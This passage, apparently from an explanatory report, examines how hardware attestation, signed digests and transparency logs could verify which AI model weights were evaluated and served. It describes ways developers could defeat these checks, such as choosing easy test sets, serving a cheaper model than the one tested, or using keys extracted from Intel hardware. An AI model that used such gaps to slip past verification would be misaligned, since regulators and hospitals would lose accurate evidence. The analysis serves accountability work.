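Laminator shifts the verifier's trust from the developer to Intel, whoever approved the measuring program, and whoever vouched for the test set. A developer could still choose an easy test set, or run twenty tests and publish only the best result, and every signature would be genuine. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can show that a computation took place but can't show that it was the right one.

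Their follow-up, *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026), runs AI agents in TEEs on a newer type of Intel processor and on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which can handle language models. The system records each action an agent takes and whether the rules allowed it. Several regulators can check this record without seeing the weights, and the signing adds less than 1% to the running time. However, the system relies on another language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations such as the EU's privacy law. The hardware's signature shows that model's output, which could still be legally wrong.

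KNOX's threat model also excludes attacks by people with physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap when a developer runs the test in its own data centre. In October 2025, researchers reported that they had extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware using a device that cost under $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key could sign invented results. A regulator could rely more on the results if someone other than the developer had custody of the machine.

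### Models offered only as a service

Many leading models are available only through the developer's servers. If the hospital uses one, the engineer never receives the weights, so she can't compute W. The developer can still publish W in the system card as a commitment, which prevents it from later claiming that the card describes different weights. An inspector with access to the weights can check the commitment, and everyone else has to rely on the inspector.

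Publishing W doesn't show that the service runs those weights. The developer could test one model, print its digest in the card, and answer the hospital's questions with a cheaper one. IETF's *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, an individual's draft since replaced by a newer one, says that a recipient currently can't determine which model produced an answer and depends on the provider's account.

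Under Sharif's proposal, the provider would sign each answer along with W, the time and a digest of the question. The engineer could check the signature and see that W matched the one in the safety case. But if the provider controls the key, it can attach W to an answer from any model. The signature would be useful mainly as evidence if an investigation later found that the provider had switched models.

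Hardware could close this gap if a TEE loaded the weights, computed W itself and kept the signing key inside. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer that includes the model's identity and evidence about the hardware. A later version of the draft covers two types of TEE but leaves out evidence from GPUs. Large models do most of their computation on GPUs, so such a receipt wouldn't cover it.

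A log entry can't replace this evidence. The IETF slides describe a case where a record of an agent's action is valid and present in the log, but the evidence about the hardware is out of date. The verifier should accept that the record exists but reject the claim that protected hardware produced it.

If suitable hardware is unavailable, an evaluator could visit the provider, compute the digest of the weights on the production servers and sign it along with the date. That would be good evidence of which weights were on the servers that day. Unannounced visits would make it riskier for the provider to switch models between visits.

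### When a signed claim turns out to be false

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model signs a safety case reporting that the model completed 3 of 40 simulated cyberattacks. A university laboratory downloads the weights, reruns the tests and finds that the model completes 13, but all the engineer's checks still succeed.

The attestation does prevent the developer from claiming that the laboratory tested another model, because W identifies the weights, or that somebody altered the figure, because D identifies the document. The developer could still claim that somebody stole its key, or that the laboratory ran the tests differently. Including digests of the test set and the settings in the attestation would help settle a dispute about the tests.

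The hospital can then keep accepting the developer's integrity claims but require safety claims to come from an independent evaluator. Revoking the key would be the wrong response, because nobody stole it and its signatures still correctly identify the developer's files. If an evaluator had signed the false figure, the hospital could search for other safety cases that relied on that evaluator. CoSAI describes a similar use of provenance claims, where auditors who find a biased model trace the bias to the data or training step responsible.

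Signing a false safety claim is more likely to expose a company to liability than to protect it, although CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A patient who sued would have evidence of what the company claimed, when, and about which weights. Signing does help an honest developer show that a harmful altered copy isn't its own release.

A developer that registered the attestation in a public log can't quietly withdraw it later. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". That accountability depends on someone discovering the falsehood. Anyone with enough computing power can retest an open-weight model. But if the model is available only as a service, the provider could give outside testers a safer version than the one it tested, and the false figure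 might go undetected until an inspector gained access to the weights.
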